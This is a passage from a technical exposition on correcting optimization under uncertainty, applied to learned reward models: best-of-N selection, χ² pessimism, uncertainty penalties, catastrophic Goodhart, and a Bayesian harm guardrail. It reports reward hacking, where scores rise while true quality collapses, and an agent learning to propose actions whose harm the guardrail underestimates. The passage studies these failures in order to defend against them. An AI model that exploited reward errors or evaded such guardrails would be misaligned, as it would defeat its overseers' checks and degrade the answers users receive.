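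The equivalence holds for modeled value but not for hidden loss. Two bits are enough to name any of the three answers in the earlier example, so a maximizer with a two-bit limit still gives the worst answer every time. A quantilizer with $q=1/4$ gives that answer 8% of the time.

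## Applying the corrections to learned reward models

There is no formula for the quality of a language model's answer, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

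$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))}} .$$

Developers train the reward model to assign scores $\hat r$ that make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. They can then retrain the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Or they can leave the language model unchanged and use *best-of-N* selection, in which it writes $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score.

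Best-of-N is plain optimization over $N$ options. The score is the modeled value, and the answer's true quality is the realized value. A larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one with a badly inflated score. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some prompt are good, with score and true quality both equal to 0.9. Another 0.1% are worthless but score 1, perhaps because they are long and sound confident. The rest are worthless and score 0.

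| $N$ | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| 77 | 0.891 | 0.817 |
| 1,000 | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at $N=77$ and then collapses. Developers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimization. The decline is usually milder in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used OASST, a small open reward model, to choose among a language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N=512$.

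### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much quality an imperfect reward model must cost. They consider any method that can sample answers from a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and see their scores and probabilities, but not their true quality $r^*$. The reward model's error for a prompt is

$$\varepsilon^2=E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big],$$

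which is 0.001 in the example. The other quantity is *coverage*, which measures how readily the base model gives the answers that a better policy $\pi^*$ would give:

$$C=E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A low $C$ means good coverage. If $\pi^*$ gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model, it gives each one 20 times as often as the base model does, so $C=20$.

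Their lower bound applies to every method, however much computation it uses. For any $C$ of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, or about 0.035 with the example's numbers. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about answers the base model rarely gives, and $\pi^*$ may rely on those answers.

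Best-of-N can lose quality in two ways. If $N$ is too small, the sample may contain no good answer, which costs roughly $C/N$, ignoring a logarithm and the range of the rewards. If $N$ is large, inflated scores do the damage. An answer can win only if it is among the $N$ draws, so its probability under best-of-N, $\pi_N(y)$, is at most $N$ times its probability under the base model. (A quantilizer with $q=1/N$ obeys the same limit.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

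$$E_{\pi_N}|\hat r-r^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_N}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]\varepsilon^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Balancing the two losses leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the general lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis could not remove this gap. For every $N$, best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ on some problems, and on others its loss grows like $\sqrt N$. Reducing the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce the unavoidable loss by the same factor, but the upper bound on best-of-N's loss by a factor of only 100.

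An important exception is when the *largest* ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is small, not just the average. A well-chosen $N$ then comes close to the lower bound, but the user has to know the right $N$, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

### A pessimistic alternative that does not decline with N

In best-of-N, $N$ sets both how much the method searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution $\pi$ with the highest value of

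$$E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

The expectation in the second term is the Pearson χ² divergence from the base model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm samples $N$ answers to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through sampled answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor after $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and returns the first one it accepts.

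A larger $N$ only makes the result a closer approximation to this fixed distribution, so it can't give an inflated score any more influence. Huang and colleagues prove that, once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, this guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.007, and the method gives a good answer 96.7% of the time and a flawed one 3.3% of the time, for an average quality of 0.87. These figures stay the same however large $N$ becomes. The guarantee only sets a minimum, so performance that starts above it can still fall. Choosing the best $\beta$ also requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which users normally don't know.

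The experiments used three sets of test questions and four reward models. The table shows results for two of the sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and $N=8{,}192$. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
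| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

Across all three sets, the pessimistic method did better than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best $\beta$ but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tasks suit best-of-N. When an answer is either right or wrong, the largest and average ratios of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are equal, the exceptional case above. The results are good evidence that the method prevents a decline, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

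### Subtracting a learned uncertainty score

Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the base model, including those the reward model judges correctly. Their method, *caution*, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning idea in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors.

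1. Freeze the reward model and take the activations at one of its layers as a target $T(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$.
2. Sample answers from the language model to the GSM8K training questions. Nobody needs to check whether they are correct.
3. Train a small network $P(x,y)$ to predict the target on these answers by minimizing the squared error.
4. For a new answer, subtract the squared error from the reward, $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$, and choose the answer with the highest result.

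The network predicts well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones, so unusual answers receive the largest penalties. Yu and colleagues tested caution on new GSM8K questions. They also tested it on MATH-500, which is harder, and BigBench-Hard, which is not mainly mathematical, without training the predictor on either.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak → $N=512$ | MATH-500, peak → $N=512$ | BigBench-Hard, peak → $N=512$ |
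|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak and removed most of the decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked better, which means that the reward model's scores favored wrong answers. A user without an answer key could not easily discover this.

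A predictor trained to match the reward model's own features gave 81.0% accuracy at $N=512$, compared with 74.9% for one trained to match a randomly initialized network at the same penalty weight. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse, because it predicted the features of unusual answers too well. In one case, a long, wrong answer had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates and fell to 996th after the penalty. That answer also wasn't in the required format, so part of the gain may come from a preference for correctly formatted answers.

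### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

A more traditional measure of uncertainty is disagreement among several reward models. Developers have combined such an *ensemble* by taking the average score, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the relative entropy penalty described earlier. If the adversary pays a price of $\beta$ per unit for changing the distribution of an answer's reward $r$, the worst-case score is

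$$-\beta\ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is large, this is close to the average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. The earlier variance approximation, $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, is exact if $r$ is normal but can otherwise subtract too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the exact formula gives 0.08, while the variance formula gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

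Accounting for uncertainty can raise an answer's score instead of lowering it. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian derivation of RLHF produces the score $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which increases with uncertainty and would make the optimizer's curse worse.

An ensemble can't correct mistakes that all its members share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if the members' errors are independent and average to zero, training on the mean of $n$ reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the members share a bias, training converges on a model that satisfies the biased reward. Developers often build all the members from the same base model, so some shared bias is likely.

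Bayesian reward models put a posterior on some of the network's parameters, which gives each score a mean and a standard deviation and makes shrinkage possible. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares a Bayesian final layer with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly disables parts of the network. It tests whether each method reports low uncertainty when it ranks two answers correctly and high uncertainty when it ranks them wrongly. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but not all. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained to score answers affected the results more than the choice of method. The experiments did not optimize anything against the scores, so they don't show which method best resists reward hacking.

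### Distributionally robust training

Preference data may also be unrepresentative. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on the worst-case distribution of preferences near the recorded one, to protect against differences among annotators, biased selection and drift. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the idea within each answer, giving more weight to passages with a high training loss.

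Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the ambiguity set around the learned reward. For each prompt, the true rewards may differ from the scores by a total of up to $\delta$. As in the earlier portfolio experiment, the worst-case value is then the average score minus $\delta$ times the largest probability. With two answers that score 1 and 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the best policy gives each a probability of one half, as if the scores were equal. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the largest possible regret. If answer $i$ has score $\hat r_i$ and probability $\pi_i$, this is

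$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i .$$

The same two answers now get probabilities of 75% and 25%, so the policy hedges but still favors the higher score.

The experiment used a separate "gold" reward model to measure true quality. The regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard RLHF algorithms (GRPO and PPO). The worst-case value method, the usual form of robustness, reached only 0.79, below both algorithms without robustness. The regret method's advantage is promising, but it comes from one benchmark. The method's uncertainty set also allows the same error for every answer, so it treats noisy and reliable scores alike.

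### Penalties for leaving the base model

RLHF usually includes a form of mild optimization. It maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the relative entropy from the base model, known in this field as the KL penalty. The solution is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

An error in the score therefore has an exponential effect. The formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta=0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.05$. With the χ² penalty, probability grows only in proportion to the score. In the example with three kinds of answer, the best KL penalty gives an average quality of 0.85, close to the χ² method's 0.87. But if the user sets $\beta$ to 0.02, the KL version gives the flawed answer 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the χ² version.

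Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest average reward that any method can reach at each distance from the base model. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N came very close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains directly on preferences) fell well below it. Best-of-N needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to reach the largest distances. These tests measured the same reward that the methods optimized, so they show that best-of-N raises the reward efficiently, which is useful only if the reward is accurate.

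### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for *heavy-tailed* scores, whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Take a base model whose scores average zero and exceed $t$ with probability $F(t)$. Now raise that probability to $c/t$ and leave the relative frequencies of answers on each side of $t$ unchanged. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, since a fraction $c/t$ of answers now score above $t$. The KL divergence is roughly

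$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{F(t)} .$$

With a heavy tail, $-\ln F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. For example, if $F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$, the divergence is about 0.15 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.0003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, although the average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, $F(t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence would stay near 10.

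If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality barely changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The χ² penalty guards better against this failure. At $t=1{,}000$, the change above has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a policy with a small χ² divergence can have a large average error only if $\varepsilon^2$ is already large.

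The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Limiting the range of the reward prevents the failure, but it can create a new error where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

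Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues assume that true quality has no upper limit, and prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps raising quality if errors are light-tailed *and* independent of it. Real reward models do get overoptimized, so the researchers suspect that the models' errors depend on quality. The KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

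### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action an AI system suggests and blocks it if the probability of serious harm could be too high. The guardrail maintains a posterior over theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm. Averaging over the theories could hide a danger that only one of them predicts, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

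To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and under them the chance of harm is 1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The probability-weighted average is 4.2%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the guardrail drops the third theory and reports 2%, which is less than the average. With $\alpha=0.04$, it keeps all three and reports 60%.

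The guarantee holds because, under Bayesian updating, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never increases on average if the data come from that theory. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior stays above $\delta$ times its prior at all times. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that product, the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the reported figure is at least the true probability of harm. This bound holds for all actions and times simultaneously, so it remains valid when an agent searches for actions with low reported harm. The data need not be independent, and conditions may change, provided that the true theory describes the changes.

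The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior probability, which rules out misspecification. The user also needs to know roughly how large that prior is. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, and a list that long will often include an alarming theory. Someone must also define harm and record it correctly. A theory that predicts recorded harm fits the data as well as one that predicts actual harm until the recording fails.

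Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten options, with an explosion whenever a reward passed a threshold. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. They leave open how to limit excessive caution and how to compute the posterior for realistic problems. A neural network that estimated the bound would also make errors, and an agent could learn to propose the actions whose harm the network underestimates.

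## Comparing the corrections by cost and by the errors they cover

When data are plentiful and the problem is smooth, no robust, regularized or Bayesian method can improve much on sample average optimization. The regret of sample average optimization shrinks like $1/n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, and *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proved that any improvement from these methods shrinks faster.

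### What Lam's theorem rules out

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The observations are independent and come from the distribution that will apply when the decision takes effect.
- The average value has a smooth peak, and the number of decision variables stays fixed as the data grow.
- The method has a tuning number $\lambda$, such as a radius or a penalty, that gives sample average optimization at $\lambda=0$. The user shrinks it toward zero as data accumulate.
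- The decision responds smoothly to both the data and $\lambda$.

With one decision variable, the proof is short. Sample average optimization misses the best decision by about $Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is normal with mean zero. The correction shifts the decision by a further $\lambda K$, where $K$ is a constant. If $C$ is the curvature of the average value at its peak, regret is about $C/2$ times the squared distance from the peak:

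$$\frac C2\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\right)^2=\frac{CY^2}{2n}+\frac{C\lambda^2K^2}{2}+\frac{C\lambda KY}{\sqrt n}.$$

The term $CY^2/2n$ is the regret of sample average optimization. The correction adds $C\lambda^2K^2/2$, which is never negative, and $C\lambda KY/\sqrt n$, which averages zero because $Y$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, both additions become negligible. If it shrinks more slowly, the first addition dominates. If it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, regret is higher on average and more variable than without the correction.

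Lam expresses the comparison as *second-order stochastic dominance*. If a function $f$ never decreases and is convex, each further unit of regret counts at least as much as the last. For every such $f$, the average of $f(\text{regret})$ is, to first order, at least as low for sample average optimization as for the corrected method. Choosing $f(y)=y$ compares average regret, and $f(y)=y^2$ gives large regrets more weight. Even someone who particularly dislikes large regrets therefore has no reason to prefer the correction.

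For the retailer who buys at 2 and sells at 5, sample average optimization with 50 days of data has an average regret of about 3 a day, with a standard deviation of about 4. The relative entropy set with $\rho=0.5$ lowers the order by about 14 units, which by the formula above raises average regret to about 5 and its standard deviation to about 6.

Lam's baseline for a parametric model is to fit the parameters and then optimize. Averaging over a posterior instead performs the same to first order, because the data eventually outweigh the prior.

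### What the theorem leaves open

The firm choosing among three projects falls outside Lam's setting because its choice is not smooth and its data are scarce. Reducing A's standard error from 4 to 0.5 would take 64 times as many pilots. With that much data on every project, plain optimization would usually find the best one unless the true values were close.

Lam lists other exceptions. For some inventory problems, specially designed methods beat the simple ones at every sample size. Regularization can help when only a few of many decision variables matter. An organization with many similar problems can gain by shrinking the solutions toward one another, as the James–Stein estimator does with estimates. In some problems without a smooth peak, where the regret of sample average optimization shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, a χ² ambiguity set can restore the faster rate.

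Lam extends the theorem to known, smooth constraints, provided that the constraints that bind at the best decision also bind at the estimated one. Constraints that depend on uncertain quantities are different. In the knapsack example, a small increase in value cannot offset an overload, so it can be worth giving up 1.5% of the value to make overloads rare.

The theorem also does not cover distribution shift. Robustness protects the retailer if demand falls but lowers profit if demand rises. Suppose average demand falls from 100 to 80 after the data end. The robust order of 78 then earns about 4 a day more than the uncorrected order of 92. If average demand instead rises to 120, the robust order earns about 6.5 a day less.

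Finally, the theorem compares only the realized values of the decisions. The forecast from sample average optimization remains just as inflated, and the comparison leaves out the variance of individual outcomes, which a little robustness reduces with little loss of average value. Lam accepts that a decision maker in a high-stakes situation may prefer a reliable bound to a slightly higher average value.

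When a robust method gets better average results than sample average optimization in an experiment, the reason is often scarce data or a distribution shift, as in Meng and colleagues' stocking test.

### When a little optimism does better

Lam's theorem does not rule out effects smaller than $1/n$. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that these effects can favor either caution or optimism. (SAA stands for sample average approximation, another name for sample average optimization.) The paper starts from the robust problem in which an adversary changes the probabilities and incurs a penalty of $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence, and extends it to negative $\delta$, where the probabilities change in the decision maker's favor. When $\delta$ is close to zero, the robust version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the modeled average, and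 the optimistic version adds one.

Changing $\delta$ moves the decision away from the best one, at a cost proportional to $\delta^2$. It also changes how much the decision varies from one dataset to the next and how sharply value falls around it. That effect is proportional to $\delta/n$ and can have either sign. For constants $\omega>0$ and $\tau$, the change in average realized value is about

$$\frac{\tau\delta}{2n}-\frac{\omega\delta^2}{2}.$$

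The best $\delta$ is $\tau/(2\omega n)$, which gains $\tau^2/(8\omega n^2)$. A slightly robust method beats the sample average if $\tau$ is positive, and a slightly optimistic one does if $\tau$ is negative. When value is a quadratic function of the decision, the sign of $\tau$ depends only on whether robustness makes the decision vary less between datasets.

In one example, a retailer buys at 9 and sells at 10, so the best order is only the 10th percentile of demand. On 90% of days, demand is a little above 250. On the rest, it falls short of 250 by about 60 on average. If a sample of 30 days includes several with low demand, sample average optimization sets the order too low. Robust optimization lowers it further, while optimistic optimization raises it. Over 5,000 simulated datasets, average profit was 189 with sample average optimization and 193 with the best optimistic version. No robust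 version averaged more than 189. The stated demand distribution allows an average of at most 191, so both figures probably come from a slightly favorable test sample, and the difference of 4 is more informative than either figure.

The gain from optimism is consistent with Lam's theorem because it shrinks like $1/n^2$. Ten times as much data reduces the regret of sample average optimization by a factor of 10 and the gain from optimism by a factor of 100. Lam also assumes that a correction only shifts the decision, whereas this gain comes largely from changing the decision's variability. Gotoh and colleagues expect Lam's conclusion to hold even when a correction changes that variability.

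The case for robustness also still holds, because it doesn't depend on a higher average. An optimistic decision has more variable outcomes, which makes it more sensitive to a wrong model. In the inventory example, the gain of 4 came with a large increase in variance. An optimistic method also makes the forecast worse, because the value it assigns to a decision is never below the sample average. If the firm added one standard error to each of its three estimates, it would fund A and expect 14.

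It is also hard to tell from data whether optimism or caution would help. In the inventory example, the bootstrap gave the right sign for $\delta$ in only 49% of datasets with 15 observations and 88% of those with 30. A retailer who wrongly chose optimism would lose a little average profit and become more exposed to errors in the model.

### How decision-focused training compares

Decision-focused training changes the predictor but not the decision rule. Whether it beats fitting the model first depends on misspecification, and Elmachtoub and colleagues explain why by comparing both with sample average optimization, which ignores the model family. If the model family contains the truth, the regret of all three methods shrinks like $1/n$, and the ranking depends on how precisely each estimates from the data. Fitting first does best because maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model,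 estimates the parameters as precisely as possible in large samples. Decision-focused training is next, and sample average optimization is last or tied with it.

If the family of distributions doesn't include the true one, more data eventually removes the noise but not the error from the family. Fitting a distribution first converges to the member of the family closest to the truth in relative entropy. Decision-focused training converges to the member that leads to the best decision, and sample average optimization converges to the best decision overall. This reverses the ranking that holds when the family is right. However, sample average optimization in its simple form can't handle a decision that must depend on current conditions, such as today's weather.

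Most real models are slightly wrong, so the amount of noise matters too. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that decision-focused training does better when misspecification is severe relative to the noise. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) finds that fitting first can still do better when the model is nearly right. For the same imperfect model, fitting first may therefore work better with a hundred observations and decision-focused training with a hundred thousand.

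Retraining cannot help if no model in the family leads to a good decision. In the dosing example, every sloping line through the origin is highest at dose 0 or dose 1, and both doses are worthless, so decision-focused training would do no better than the original fit. Picking the best dose in the historical data would find the peak.

Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, argue that even a well-trained predictor needs a robust decision rule, because decision-focused training does not remove noise, misspecification or distribution shift. In a linear problem, a small prediction error can also move the decision from one corner of the feasible region to a distant one. They compared four methods on transportation and portfolio problems:

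| Method | How they trained the predictor | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | For accuracy | Plain |
| SPO+ | For the plain decision | Plain |
| Robustness added afterwards | For the plain decision | Robust |
| Integrated robust training | For the robust decision | Robust |

The robust rule protects against all prediction errors within a ball. With a suitable radius, it is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the squared decision variables, which makes the decision change gradually as the predictions change. Integrated robust training had the lowest or nearly the lowest decision loss in every setting reported, though its predictions were often less accurate than those of the other methods. Its advantage in decision loss was clearest with small samples, many decision variables and strong misspecification.

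This is good evidence that someone who trains a predictor for a robust rule should include that rule in the training. It is weaker evidence about corrections that don't change the predictor, because the comparison doesn't include an accurate predictor followed by a robust decision. The comparison also measures the quality of decisions, not the reliability of certificates. If the penalty is too strong, the easier training loss that Tan and colleagues use may settle on an inferior predictor, and more data will not fix this.

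Decision-focused training can also target reliability. Most such methods minimize average regret, while *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) minimizes the average of the worst regrets. That protects against bad decisions, but a predictor trained this way still doesn't give the firm a safe budget.

### The three projects side by side

The table applies the methods to the firm's estimates of 10, 8 and 6. The reported value is the posterior mean for shrinkage, the certificate for the robust and conformal methods, and the modeled value for the others. The expected realized values use the two earlier priors, which have means of 5 and 9 and each have a standard deviation of 2. The fourth column gives the chance, under the prior with a mean of 5, that the choice is worth at least the reported value.

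| Method | Choice | Reported value | Chance of reaching it | Expected realized value, prior mean 5 | Expected realized value, prior mean 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimization | A | 10.0 | 1% | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Shrinkage, prior mean 5 | B | 7.4 | 50% | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Shrinkage, prior mean 9 | A | 9.2 | 4% | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Box with $k=1$, or relative entropy with $\rho=0.5$ | B | 7.0 | 67% | 7.4 | 8.2 |
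| Box with $k=5$ | C | 3.5 | Over 99% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Ellipsoid with $k=1$ | 19% A, 81% B | 7.3 | 43% | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Wasserstein ball in units of value, radius 3 | 77% A, 23% B | 7.1 | 28% | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Conformal set with 90% coverage | B | 6.4 | 87% | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Quantilizer with $q=2/3$ | A or B at random | 9.0 | 4% | 6.7 | 8.7 |

Several methods lead to the same choice and differ only in the value they give for it. If the prior mean is 5, B is the right project, and the firm can budget for 7.4, 7.0 or 6.4, depending on how harmful a shortfall would be. Shrinkage can also give a cautious figure. The 10th percentile of B's posterior distribution is 6.3, which is close to the conformal certificate but, unlike the certificate, depends on the prior.

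Judging the methods by a prior favors shrinkage, which comes out best by construction if the prior is correct, just as judging them by the lowest value in the box would favor the max-min rule.

It is fairer to compare the corrections when their settings are wrong. Shrinking toward 9 when the true prior mean is 5 costs the firm 1.4 on average, and shrinking toward 5 when it is 9 costs 1.0. The box with $k=1$ costs nothing if the prior mean is 5 and 1.0 if it is 9. With $k=5$, the costs are 1.5 and 3.0. Robust optimization lets the firm avoid settling on a prior, but a badly chosen $k$ can cost more than a badly chosen prior.

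All these figures assume that noise is the only error. None of them would reflect an omission such as the cost of A's pollution.

### Matching the correction to the error

A certificate calibrated for noise doesn't cover misspecification or omissions, so it makes sense to look for those problems before refining a radius or a prior. An analyst can ask people affected by the decision what the objective omits, and check how many past cases resemble the proposed decision.

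The firm can combine corrections for different errors, for example by shrinking its estimates before quantilizing. It can also build a conformal set around shrunken estimates, as long as it shrinks the estimates from past rounds in the same way before scoring them. But two corrections for the same error can penalize an uncertain option twice.

More data may help more than a better correction if the data could change the decision. Liu warns against collecting data only where predictions are most uncertain. With a prior mean of 5, learning A's exact value before choosing would raise the firm's expected realized value by 0.22, compared with 0.02 for B. A fourth project with an estimate of −20 and a standard error of 4 would be as uncertain as A, but learning its value would almost never change the choice.

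| Main source of error | Data available | What the decision maker needs | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A large sample and a smooth problem | The highest average value | Sample average optimization, with OIC or cross-validation to correct the forecast | Rare events missing from the data |
| Noise | Estimates and standard errors for many comparable options | A good average and an accurate forecast | Shrinkage | A wrong prior or understated standard errors |
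| Noise | Reliable standard errors but no agreed prior | A lower bound on realized value | An ellipsoidal or budgeted set, or a divergence set if the decision affects the spread of outcomes | Too large a set |
| Misspecification | Past outcomes for every option, and access to the predictor | Low regret | Sample average optimization where it applies, otherwise decision-focused training | No model in the family leads to a good decision |
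| Misspecification | A black-box predictor and exchangeable past cases with outcomes for every option | A bound that holds in a stated share of cases | A conformal set | A low certificate if the predictor is poor |
| Misspecification | Few or no past cases like the proposed decision | A trustworthy estimate of its value | A randomized trial | Cost and delay |
| Distribution shift | A limit on how far conditions could move | A bound that holds for any shift within the limit | A Wasserstein ball, with distance in units that suit the problem | A shift larger than the limit |
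| Distribution shift | Some recent cases from the new conditions | A bound that holds in a stated share of cases | A conformal set recalibrated on those cases | Too few cases for a useful set |
| An objective that omits something | A record of ordinary decisions that rarely cause hidden harm | A limit on average hidden harm | A quantilizer applied once to the whole plan | Harmful behavior in the base distribution |
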